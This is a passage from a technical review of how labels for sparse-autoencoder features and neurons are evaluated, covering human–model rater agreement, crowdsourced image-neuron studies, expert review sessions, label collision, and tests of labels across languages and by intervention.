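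Judged against one person's labels, Qwen found 98% of the texts that showed the effect, and 90% of the texts it listed did show it. A second person agreed with the first on 93% of the texts, only slightly more often than Qwen did. Both people used descriptions that Qwen had written, so the check shows that Qwen applies its own descriptions much as a person would. It does not show whether a person who saw only the texts would have described the same effect.

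### The 723 candidate features

People and the scoring model agreed much less in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*. The researchers looked for features that control personality traits, such as extraversion, in a model with 8 billion parameters. They steered each candidate feature at several strengths and asked the steered model how it would behave in situations such as a social gathering. They told Qwen3, the scoring model, to accept a feature only if the answers were coherent and moved clearly from one end of the trait to the other. The psychologists gave their own yes-or-no verdicts on each feature's validity, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

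Because Qwen3 and the psychologists judged the same 723 candidates, the published totals and the overlap of 103 determine every other count.

| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Qwen3 rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The paper emphasises that Qwen3 found 75% of the psychologists' 138 features, but the psychologists confirmed only 36% of the 286 features it accepted. If Qwen3 had accepted 286 features at random, it would have found about 55 of the 138, or 40%. It therefore found about twice as many as random selection would, which is less impressive than the 75% suggests.

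The paper gives no kappa for Qwen3 against the psychologists, but the figure of about 0.31 follows from these counts. Qwen3 and the psychologists gave the same verdict on 103 + 402 = 505 features, or 69.8%. The agreement to expect by chance is

Pe = (286/723 × 138/723) + (437/723 × 585/723) = 0.076 + 0.489 = 0.565

Kappa is then (0.698 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) ≈ 0.31. Much of the shortfall from perfect agreement arises because Qwen3 chose more features than the psychologists did. Even if its 286 choices had included all 138 of the psychologists' features, kappa would have been only 0.53. The rest comes from the 35 features that Qwen3 missed. A stricter prompt might not solve the problem, because Qwen3's instructions already told it to be conservative and to reject a feature when unsure.

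The task was objective enough for people to agree on. Before their discussion, the psychologists had an average Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. Qwen3's kappa is not exactly comparable, because it measures agreement with the consensus the psychologists reached afterwards, but the gap is large.

Qwen3 may have done worse than the model in the study by Danilov and colleagues because its task was harder. Recognising a described effect in one text is easier than deciding whether a change across several texts is clear enough to count. The researchers' solution was to have a psychologist audit the model's judgments and to send uncertain cases to all three psychologists. The audit has to include the features that the model rejected, because a psychologist who checked only the 286 accepted features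 could remove the 183 bad choices but would not find the 35 that the model wrongly rejected.

### Crowdworkers and image neurons

Large human studies of neuron descriptions have mostly used image models. They usually show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask how well a description fits. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only recall. If a neuron fires only on lizards, the description "animals" fits every top image, and the raters never see the dogs and birds that don't activate the neuron. They also never see the images that activate it weakly, so the studies measure recall only for the neuron's strongest responses.

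Oikarinen and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to select the images that contain the thing a neuron's description names. They scored each description by the correlation, across a whole collection of images, between the presence of that thing in an image and the neuron's activation. Having three workers mark every image would cost about $600 per description, so the team estimated the correlation from a small sample.

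A random sample works badly because most concepts are rare. If one image in a thousand shows a lizard, 90 random images have a 9% chance of including one. The team used importance sampling, which draws the most informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The correlation is the average of a × c over all images, where a is the neuron's activation and c is the presence of the concept, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Images where this product is large, whether positive or negative, affect the correlation most.

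The team does not know c before the workers answer, so it uses a guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text matches an image. It draws each image with a probability q that is roughly proportional to the size of a × c under SigLIP's guess. A small constant gives every image some chance of selection. The estimate of the correlation from n images is then

ρ ≈ (1/n) × Σ (p/q) × a × c

where p is the probability of drawing the image in a purely random sample. An image that is 50 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts for one fiftieth as much. This correction keeps the oversampling from biasing the result.

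The sample also includes images that do not fit the description. When a concept such as "lizard" is rare, c is very large for any image that contains it, so that image is much more likely than an ordinary one to be sampled, whether or not it activates the neuron. Images that contain the concept but do not activate the neuron show when a description is too broad. Importance sampling needed one thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach about the same accuracy.

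The workers also made mistakes, giving the wrong answer about 13% of the time on five neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as lizards. If only one of a thousand images shows a lizard, a worker with that error rate would wrongly mark about 130 of the others. The team therefore combined the workers' answers using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how likely the concept was to appear. If that chance is 1%, it rises to only 31% after two workers report a lizard, and to 75% after a third does.

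The team could also use SigLIP's guess for each image as the starting probability. This cut the ratings needed by about another factor of five, but made the evaluation rely less on human judgment. In the main study, two workers judged each image. When they disagreed, their answers cancelled out, leaving SigLIP's guess as the result.

The main study covered 100 neurons each from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B-16, and each of five methods supplied one description per neuron. The study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the savings. The table gives the average correlations, first with the same low starting probability for every image ("people only") and then with SigLIP's guesses.

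| Method | ResNet-50, people only | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B-16, people only | ViT-B-16, with SigLIP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 | 0.195 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 | 0.160 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 | 0.125 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.120 |

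MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect use language models to write descriptions, and neither beat the simpler methods on average. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that both focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. Linear Explanations chooses from a fixed list of concepts, but it is designed to fit the neuron's whole range of activations. The team thinks language models might do better on SAE features, whose top examples are more representative of the rest of their behaviour.

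The lead of Linear Explanations is less secure than it looks from the averages. The version in the study uses SigLIP to produce its descriptions, so it may benefit when SigLIP also helps to judge them. On ViT-B-16, its lead over CLIP-Dissect grows from 0.03 to 0.05 when SigLIP's guesses are included. When only people's guesses are counted, it still comes first on both networks, but its lead is only slightly larger than the combined standard error. Members of the study's team also developed the top two methods.

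When SigLIP scored the study's descriptions by itself, it ranked the five methods in the same order as people did on ViT-B-16. On ResNet-50, it ranked Describe-and-Dissect fourth, whereas people alone ranked it second. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the automatic ranking is reliable, which is fair for the top-ranked method but less so for the others.

### Mistakes that people and models share

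These studies support using a model in place of a person for simple judgments when both would see the same evidence. They do not show that those judgments are correct, because a person and a model can make the same mistake. Results from Jin and colleagues suggest that this happens often. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini got about 8% of its "fires" or "does not fire" predictions wrong, or about 35 out of 450. Each annotator disagreed with it on no more than 15 predictions, and so must have shared at least 20 of its errors. If the annotators and the model had made errors at the same rate but independently, each annotator would have disagreed with the model on about 65 predictions.

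This is probably because both worked from the same activating examples. When those examples leave out part of what a feature does, a careful person and a good model will come to the same wrong conclusion. Having more people read the same examples would make the agreement figure more precise but would not correct the mistake.

The odd-one-out test can hide errors in the same way. For the feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", all four activating passages contain "stop", and the intruder rarely does. If a person and a model both interpret the feature as responding to every "stop", they will still choose the intruder correctly almost every time.

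A plausible explanation can also mislead both people and the scoring model. One feature in *From Input to Output* activates on "alone" and promotes words such as "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". The system's explanation is that isolation evokes strongly negative feelings. The system tested what activates the feature by writing new prompts, and tested what the feature promotes by intervening on it. But a model judged the link between the two by whether the evidence seemed to support it. People also readily associate loneliness with bad feelings, so their approval would add little evidence that the explanation is right.

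Danilov and colleagues ran a control showing that agreement about an effect can be weak evidence about a feature. They steered Gemma with 50 random directions in each of three layers and gave the texts to the same judge. They kept a feature only if at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the effect in at least two of six groups. In the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed this test. Human readers would probably have confirmed most of these effects, because they agreed closely with the judge on real features. The effects were real, but almost any strong push on the model's activations can change its text in some consistent way.

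The random directions and the real features had different kinds of effects. The researchers sorted the effects by hand and put 69% to 85% of the random directions that had passed in an "indistinct" category, compared with 21% to 26% of the real features. A few of the real features made the model's characters behave more like its usual assistant, but none of the random directions did.

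## Expert review sessions, and how far experts agree with one another

Researchers who train an SAE often look through a sample of its features and report the share they could make sense of. Few of these reviews measure whether a second expert would agree. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which compares two types of SAE, five raters judged 150 features from one model and seven raters judged 192 from another, but only one rater judged each feature. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), two of the authors inspected 30 features per SAE together and judged about 80% of the features from GPT-2 Small interpretable. The researchers expected errors in both directions, because they might have read a single meaning into features that have several, or missed patterns too abstract to spot.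 Kappa can't be calculated for either study, because no feature received two independent verdicts.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues had three interpretability researchers try out DECODE, a visual tool they had built for finding faulty labels, and collected some overlapping verdicts. The sessions also show how experts work through features and how long it takes them, which is rarely recorded.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

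The features came from one SAE on layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had each labelled every feature. DECODE grouped phrases with similar meanings from a feature's three labels, so experts could see where the labels agreed. It also showed passages from every quarter of the feature's activation range, along with the labels' detection, fuzzing and embedding scores.

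The three experts (P1, P2 and P3) had one to three years of experience in interpretability. They first compared pairs of similar features, then judged whether the labels fitted each feature, and finally looked for the cause of each failure. DECODE selected the features to show them, first typical ones, then ones that were hard to classify. A classifier trained on each expert's verdicts then sorted the remaining features. The table gives each expert's totals for the whole SAE, with the number judged by hand in brackets.

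| Category | Meaning | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels capture the pattern in the activating examples | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy activation | The activating examples have no coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a surface pattern, such as a shared piece of a word | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
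| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, domain or tone | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

The experts worked for 127, 112 and 132 minutes. Their average time per judgment ranged from about half a minute to just over a minute, depending on the expert and the stage, and the search for causes was the slowest part. Many judgments were intermediate steps, so each feature that reached a final category took about 1.2 to 1.4 minutes of an expert's time. At that pace, one person would need 340 to 390 hours to review the whole SAE. Kim and colleagues paid $70 an hour, so a single review would cost roughly $24,000 to $28,000.

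After the classifier added its judgments, the share of well-explained features was 51% for P1, 46% for P2 and 45% for P3. The closeness of these figures is weak evidence that the experts agreed, because the figures contain very little expert judgment. P1 judged 41 features well explained, and the classifier added the other 8,362. DECODE's default settings may also have made the totals more similar. Before the experts judged any labels, DECODE sent features whose average score fell below a cutoff to the group that needed revision. Experts could change the cutoff, but Kim and colleagues set its default to make the two groups roughly equal.

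The totals for the rarer categories are much less stable. For example, P2's total for missed syntax is 17 times P1's. One of the two classifiers had learned that category from six examples and the other from three.

### How closely the experts agreed

Kappa for pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The published counts imply that the number of features both experts judged by hand was 16 for P1 and P2, 18 for P2 and P3, and 25 for P1 and P3. If the kappas come from these shared features, as seems likely, they are very imprecise. Assuming 40% agreement by chance, a kappa of 0.57 on 20 features has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3, so the differences between the three pairs may be due to chance.

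Kim and colleagues found that the experts differed mainly in strictness, with one calling a feature well explained where another saw noise. This disagreement matters because the judgment determines whether anyone should use the label. The number of categories may also have lowered agreement, since the two raters in *From Input to Output* had a lower kappa when choosing among three kinds of relation than when making pass-or-fail decisions.

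### Judgments by hand and judgments by classifier

To measure how good the verdicts were, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had placed in a final category by hand. They compared verdicts with the reference using macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall for one category:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here precision and recall measure how well the verdicts for a category match the reference set. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the five categories' F1 values, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. Missed syntax and missed context together cover 27 of the 233 features but carry two fifths of the weight in that average. Someone who got all 27 wrong and every other feature right would be right 88% of the time but have a macro-F1 of at most 0.6.

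| Source of the verdicts | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert's verdicts, including those from the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Only the features the expert judged by hand | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| Only the features the classifier judged | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

The classifier lost most of what the experts had contributed. Kim and colleagues point out that the test was difficult because DECODE had selected many of the 233 features for their ambiguity. The classifier may do better on ordinary features, but someone would have to check a random sample of its classifications to find out. P1 suggested adding such a check to the tool.

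Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgments, but the sessions are only weak evidence for having several people look at the same feature. They are good evidence for having people look at more features. The three experts together had judged every feature in the reference set by hand, so their combined result contains no classifier verdicts, and this explains most of the rise from about 0.4 to 0.62. Replacing those verdicts with manual ones produced a net gain of 158 correct labels across the three sessions, while majority voting produced a net gain of 9. The combined result also falls within the range of 0.60 to 0.65 that individual experts achieved on the features they judged by hand.

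The most useful result is that experts, with the classifier's help, recognised 67% to 87% of the features that the reference set classes as noise. A rule that used only the automatic scores recognised just 10% of them and put 58% in the well-explained category. The rule's pass mark was an average score of 0.35. Random guessing earns 0.5 on each score, so the mark looks lenient unless DECODE rescales the averages, and a higher one might have accepted less noise. However, the experts accepted only 55% to 75% of the features that the reference set classes as well explained, compared with 84% for the rule. Keeping only the labels an expert accepted would give a cleaner set but discard a quarter to almost half of the good ones.

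All of these figures measure agreement with a weak reference set. One of the paper's authors labelled the 233 features, and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled them separately. The author then read Claude's reasons before settling on the final answers. The author did not see the experts' verdicts and spent about eight hours, or two minutes per feature, which is somewhat longer than the experts took. Even so, Kim and colleagues describe the result as one author's interpretation of the categories and not as ground truth. An expert with a macro-F1 of 0.65 agreed with that author more often than one with 0.60, but was not necessarily right more often. The author also worked from the same screens as the experts, so the reference set would also miss any fault that those screens hide.

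### Reading the machine's account first

P1 and P3 looked at the activating examples and formed their own idea of each feature before reading the explainers' shared phrases. P2 read the phrases first. For feature 10361, the main phrase was the word "missing". P2 searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as needing revision. Later, while looking for the cause of the failure, P2 noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and changed the verdict to well explained. P2 reversed two more verdicts in the same way.

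Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and recommend that tools show the evidence before the machine's explanation. Fluent labels initially led P2 to reject good labels, apparently by making P2's search too literal, whereas the usual worry is that a fluent label will persuade the reader. P1 also borrowed the idea of "careful examination of records" from the explainers when the examples for feature 582 made no sense, but then went back to the examples, found several that did not fit and rejected the labels.

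Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, and because P2 chose the reading order, other differences between the experts could explain them. P2 also had the highest macro-F1 on features judged by hand, so either any harm was small or the later reversals corrected it. Larger experiments outside interpretability are better suited to measuring how explanations influence readers. Kim and colleagues' advice is still sensible and takes little effort to follow, although DECODE departs from it in the first stage by placing the highest-scoring label above each feature's examples.

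### When a true label does not identify its feature

P1 examined two features whose labels were accurate but did not reveal a fault in how the features divide words. Feature 13256 fires on "state" and is correctly labelled "references to 'state'". Feature 13143 fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state". The boundary between them is arbitrary, and P1 noticed it only by reading the two sets of examples side by side. Someone who used feature 13143 to find words beginning with "sta" would miss "state", one of the most common.

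In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann measures how often features share a label, which is a more general version of this problem. Experts had labelled 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M with only 235 distinct phrases. (The paper's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, add up to 747, and the one duplicate McCann mentions does not explain the difference.) Of the 722 features, 593 (82%) share their label with at least one other. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 layers and four kinds of model component.

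McCann expresses the loss in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Picking out one of 722 features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The average number of bits still missing after someone reads the label is

H = Σ (n/722) × log₂ n

where the sum runs over the distinct labels and n is the number of features with that label. The result is 2.85 bits, which is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. "Plural nouns" alone contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or 0.93 bits, about a third of the total.

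A researcher who reads that a model used its "plural nouns" feature cannot tell which of those 101 features it was, or whether switching off another one would have the same effect, even though all 101 labels could be true and each could do well on a detection test. The experts often knew more about the features than the labels included. Their notes on these features include "algebra contexts" and "multiple languages", and 39 of the 70 notes in the whole collection contain a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

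McCann proposes a test for this. For each feature, the test finds others that fire on similar passages, then pairs a passage where only the first feature fires with one where only its neighbour does. A language model judges how well the label fits each passage. If it fits both equally well, the result will be close to 0.5, even if the label does well on detection. The test would also show a problem with labelling feature 13143 "words that begin with 'sta'", because "state" fits that label too. With eight neighbours and four pairs of passages for each, the test would take about 32 times as much computation as a single detection score, and McCann has not yet run it.

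### Whether machine labels must be worse

McCann argues that machine-written labels must overlap even more than the experts' labels do, because the models that write them are given less evidence, use a narrower style and are scored in a way that does not reward distinguishing similar features. McCann acknowledges that this is untested.

The argument about scoring is reasonable, because a broad label loses very little on a standard detection test, as happened with the "stop" feature. The other arguments are weaker, partly because the 722 features are an unusual collection. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) labelled features that affect how a model chooses between singular and plural verbs, along with some that affect a classifier of people's professions. Features chosen for their effect on plural verbs will include many that respond to plural nouns. The team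 also describes on the project page how it sorted the labelled features into groups by function, and short, repeated labels work well for that. A random sample of features might have produced far fewer repeats, even from the same experts.

McCann also assumes that the experts saw each feature's full activation pattern. At least for the profession classifier, Marks and colleagues worked from Neuronpedia pages, which showed the examples that activated the feature most strongly and the feature's direct effect on the model's output. It isn't clear that this is more evidence than an explainer gets from reading examples across the whole range of activation strengths.

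Machine-written labels don't always have a narrower style, either. The experts' labels average about three words, while one Gemma-2-2B feature on Neuronpedia has the 11-word label "code documentation with comments, annotations, and specific characters used in code". Long labels like this will rarely match word for word, so McCann's count might well find fewer repeats among machine labels. It would then underestimate the problem, because labels can overlap in meaning without matching. Another Neuronpedia feature, from a different layer of the same model, has the label "code structures and annotations related to repository and data management in programming". A reader given a passage of annotated code would struggle to guess which of the two labels belonged to it. Although these are only two examples, they show that a fair comparison has to count similar meanings.

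Explainers can also make labels too specific, which is a different fault from the one McCann predicts. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) reports that a feature's top activating examples are often very similar to one another, which pushes the explainer towards whatever literal pattern they share. The choice of explainer also matters. For one feature in *SAEExplainer*, Neuronpedia's label was about web development instructions, and passages written to fit it did not activate the feature at all. A different machine explainer identified the programming language Dart and named particular objects in the code, and passages written from that label activated the feature strongly. McCann has shown that expert labels can be true and still fail to single out a feature, but it is not yet known whether machine labels do better or worse.

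### Judgments good enough to act on

Some uses of expert judgment do not require a label to single out its feature. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then examined the 67 features behind the decisions of the Pythia version, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched those off. On a balanced set of men and women from both professions, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender. Switching off 55 random SAE features changed almost nothing. Switching off the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, identified using gender labels that the researchers' own review had not used, worked no better overall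 than switching off the 55 they had chosen by judgment.

This is stronger evidence than agreement between experts, because the classifier's later behaviour tested whether the judgments were right. But the experts only had to decide whether a feature was relevant to a person's profession, which took only a rough understanding of the feature. In the Gemma version they also rejected 43 of the 46 features, so removing all 46 without review might have worked nearly as well. The random control does not test that possibility.

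The experts in the DECODE sessions had to answer a harder question without some of the evidence they needed. A well-explained feature's labels were supposed to fit its activating examples and distinguish them from other passages, but the screen showed only passages where the feature fires. The automatic scores were the only evidence about other passages, and P1 disregarded them, P3 made little use of them and P2 never changed a verdict because of them. If the "stop" feature had been in the set, all three could have accepted "the word 'stop'" as its label without seeing any passage where the word appears and the feature doesn't fire. P3 asked for a way to type in new text and see whether the feature fired.

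## Experiments that test labels on new text and by intervention

Since 2023, several teams have tested labels on passages the explainer was not given, or by changing a feature's value and observing the effect on the model's output. Many labels that looked good failed these tests. Some were wrong, some held over only part of the range they seemed to cover, and some described features that had no single meaning.

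### The observational test and the intervention test

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues tested labels that Bills and colleagues had generated with GPT-4 for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 at random from the roughly 1,700 labels whose simulation score, also produced with GPT-4, was at least 0.8. Only about 0.6% of the network's neurons have a label that scored this high.

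Their observational test checks whether a neuron fires on all the inputs that its label names and on no others. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one into a sentence. The team also searched a large body of text for strings that make the neuron fire, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covers them. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid, and removed the bad and ambiguous ones.

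The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, meaning that the neurons did not fire on 36% of the strings their labels described, and half of the strings they did fire on fell outside the label. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday, and it also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. GPT-4's labels still did much better than labels paired with random neurons, with an average F1 of 0.56 compared with zero.

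Within this group, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate (the correlation with F1 was −0.1). That is partly because all the scores were between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little room for a correlation. But Huang and colleagues also calculate how rarely simulation catches a label that is too broad. Suppose the label is "the years 2000 and 2001" and the neuron fires only on "2000". The simulation score came from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones, and only a random passage could reveal the mistake. If a share p of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five does is

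1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If p is one in a thousand, the test would catch the error about once in 200 tries. The observational test catches it immediately, because half of its strings for this label would be "2001".

Some of GPT-4's labels were too vague to test properly. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether a question mark should activate the neuron, and more than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Vague labels probably do better when a person reviews them, since almost any example will fit.

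The intervention test checks whether the model uses a neuron for the concept in its label. For example, the model is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", and the neuron's value is replaced with the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues never found a task in which changing one neuron had such an effect, so they changed groups of neurons with similar labels. Their tasks included converting miles, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital.

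On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as the same number of random neurons. Neurons with labels about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen because their activity tracked the relevant words in the test prompts. This was a hard standard, since the labels came from other text, but it shows that choosing neurons by label missed more influential ones.

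The error rates are for labels that an explainer from 2023 wrote for neurons in an old model. Newer labels might do better, because SAE features tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do and explainers have improved. More recent experiments have tested this.

### The same sentences in English, Russian and Serbian

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tests whether a feature labelled for some content still fires when that content appears in another language or alphabet. The test used 300 sentences from news, travel writing and children's reference text. Each sentence appeared in English, in Russian and twice in Serbian, once in each of the alphabets Serbs use, Latin and Cyrillic. Serbian text can be converted between the two alphabets mechanically and without loss.

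The features came from SAEs on four layers of Gemma-3-27B, with 16,384 features per layer. The labels came from Neuronpedia's pipeline, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one explainer and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as another. Karne first looked for features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both is probably responding to something in the meaning. A language model then removed features whose labels described form instead of content. At layer 53, this left 1,392 feature-sentence pairs, involving 555 features.

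Karne then checked whether each feature also fired on the other versions of its sentence. The table gives the miss rates for features with Claude's labels.

| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic divided by Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
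| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

A feature at layer 40 labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier when it was written in English, Russian or Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. A reader could not tell this from the label. Sometimes the reverse happens. A feature labelled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in Cyrillic but not in Latin script.

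The features still responded to meaning in Serbian most of the time. At layer 53, they failed to fire on 34.6% of sentences with the relevant meaning, compared with about 95% of unrelated sentences.

### What the two alphabets isolate

The gap between English and Serbian could have many causes, such as grammar, word order or translation quality. Feature selection also widens it, because a feature had to fire on English and Russian to enter the test but did not have to fire on Serbian. Karne therefore treats the gap as an upper bound.

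The two Serbian versions contain the same words in the same order, and neither was used to choose the features, so none of this applies to the gap between them. The 9 points between 25.6% and 34.6% must therefore come from the alphabet and how the model processes it. The cause of the other 18 points, between the English paraphrases and Latin-script Serbian, is much harder to identify.

The effect of the alphabet could have more than one cause. Gemma splits Cyrillic Serbian into about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin script. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in how many active features the two versions shared, but did not run the same check on the miss rates. Karne favours training data as the explanation. English makes up 40% to 45% of web pages, Russian 6% to 7% and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian websites seem to use Latin script more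 often than Cyrillic. The miss rates at layer 53 follow the same order. This is consistent with Karne's explanation, but nobody has trained a model on more Cyrillic Serbian to see whether the gap closes.

The gap between the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets also grew in deeper layers of two smaller models. In the smallest, Gemma-3-1B, features in the deepest layer tested missed 49% of the Latin-script sentences and 58% of the Cyrillic ones, compared with 6% of the English paraphrases.

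### Why two explainers agreed

Claude and Gemini often wrote nearly the same label. Both chose "diseases and conditions" for the feature that missed Latin-script Serbian and "musical instruments" for another feature with uneven coverage. If a feature's top activating examples are mostly in English, neither explainer could have detected that the feature is unreliable in Serbian. Karne suggests drawing the examples from several languages but has not tried it.

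At layer 53, the Cyrillic miss rate was 1.35 times the Latin rate for features with Claude's labels and 1.36 times for features with Gemini's. Karne takes this as a sign that the failure lies in the features rather than in either explainer. That seems right, but the close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labels only determined which features stayed in the test, and both sets of features came from the same pool with the same firing record. The ratios were also similar without the label filter.

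Karne also inspected 60 of the misses by hand. The label fitted the feature's top activating examples at least partly in 92% of them, so a reviewer who looked only at those examples would have approved nearly all of the labels. But the labelled concept appeared, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences that the feature had missed. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that its label did not cover. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on an English sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands.

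In such a case the label was already failing in English, and a reader of the label would expect the feature not to fire in Serbian. So the miss rates in the table do not exactly measure how often features miss their labelled content. It is hard to say whether the true rates are higher or lower, because Karne did not check how often the concept was present when the features fired.

The figure of 34.6% also reflects Karne's choice to check for firing only on the last token of each sentence. A feature that fired on the word "skier" but not on the last token would count as a miss, although an auditor who scanned every token would have seen it. A more general feature may have fired in its place. The study has only 300 sentences and three languages, two of which are closely related. Most of these limitations don't undermine the comparison between the alphabets, because they apply to both versions,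 but 34.6% is not an estimate of how much Serbian content an audit would miss.

### Missed passages that people cannot tell apart

Features can also fail to fire on familiar content even when the language stays the same. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave 15 activating examples for a feature to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it to write ten similar texts. They measured the feature's sensitivity, the share of the new texts on which it fires.

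The researchers deliberately left the label out of the instructions so that a poor label could not cause a miss. In early trials, the new texts GPT-4.1 mini wrote were less likely to activate the feature when it was given the label along with the examples than when it was given the examples alone, apparently because some labels were too general.

Most features in the main experiment, which used an SAE with about a million features, were fairly reliable. Among the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The score's correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24, so it was not very useful for finding the unreliable features.

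GPT-4.1 mini may have written texts that were not really similar to a feature's activating examples, so Tian and colleagues had people compare single texts with those examples without knowing where each text came from. The readers rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 texts that had activated it. The samples are small, and at least one reader was an author of the paper, but the two figures are close.

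This is probably the most direct evidence that human agreement can reveal little about a feature's coverage. The readers judged content well and rejected every unrelated control text, but they had no way to tell which of the matching texts would activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues mention one known cause of low sensitivity, called feature absorption. A mathematics feature may fail to fire on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra feature fires instead, and training rewards an SAE for using fewer features at once. This fits their finding that larger SAEs are less sensitive. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The true averages may well be lower, because the team tested only features that fired fairly often and still fired on shortened versions of their examples. These criteria excluded 79%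 of the features in the million-feature SAEs.

### Telling the three faults apart

When a feature does not activate on a new passage, that result does not show what is wrong, so it helps to measure several things at once. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,000 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote the test passages and rated how strongly each text expressed the labelled concept. The table gives the average results for Neuronpedia's labels on SAEs of two sizes. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

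| Measure | What it tests | 16,000 features | 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether passages written from the label activate the feature more than random passages do | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Responsiveness | Whether real passages that contain the concept activate the feature more than those that don't | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Purity | Whether strong activations occur only on passages that contain the concept | 0.60 | 0.56 |
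| Faithfulness | Whether changing the feature's value makes the model write about the concept | 0.17 | 0.13 |

A clarity of 0.43 means roughly that a passage written from the label activates the feature more strongly than a random passage does in 72% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Faithfulness is

(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

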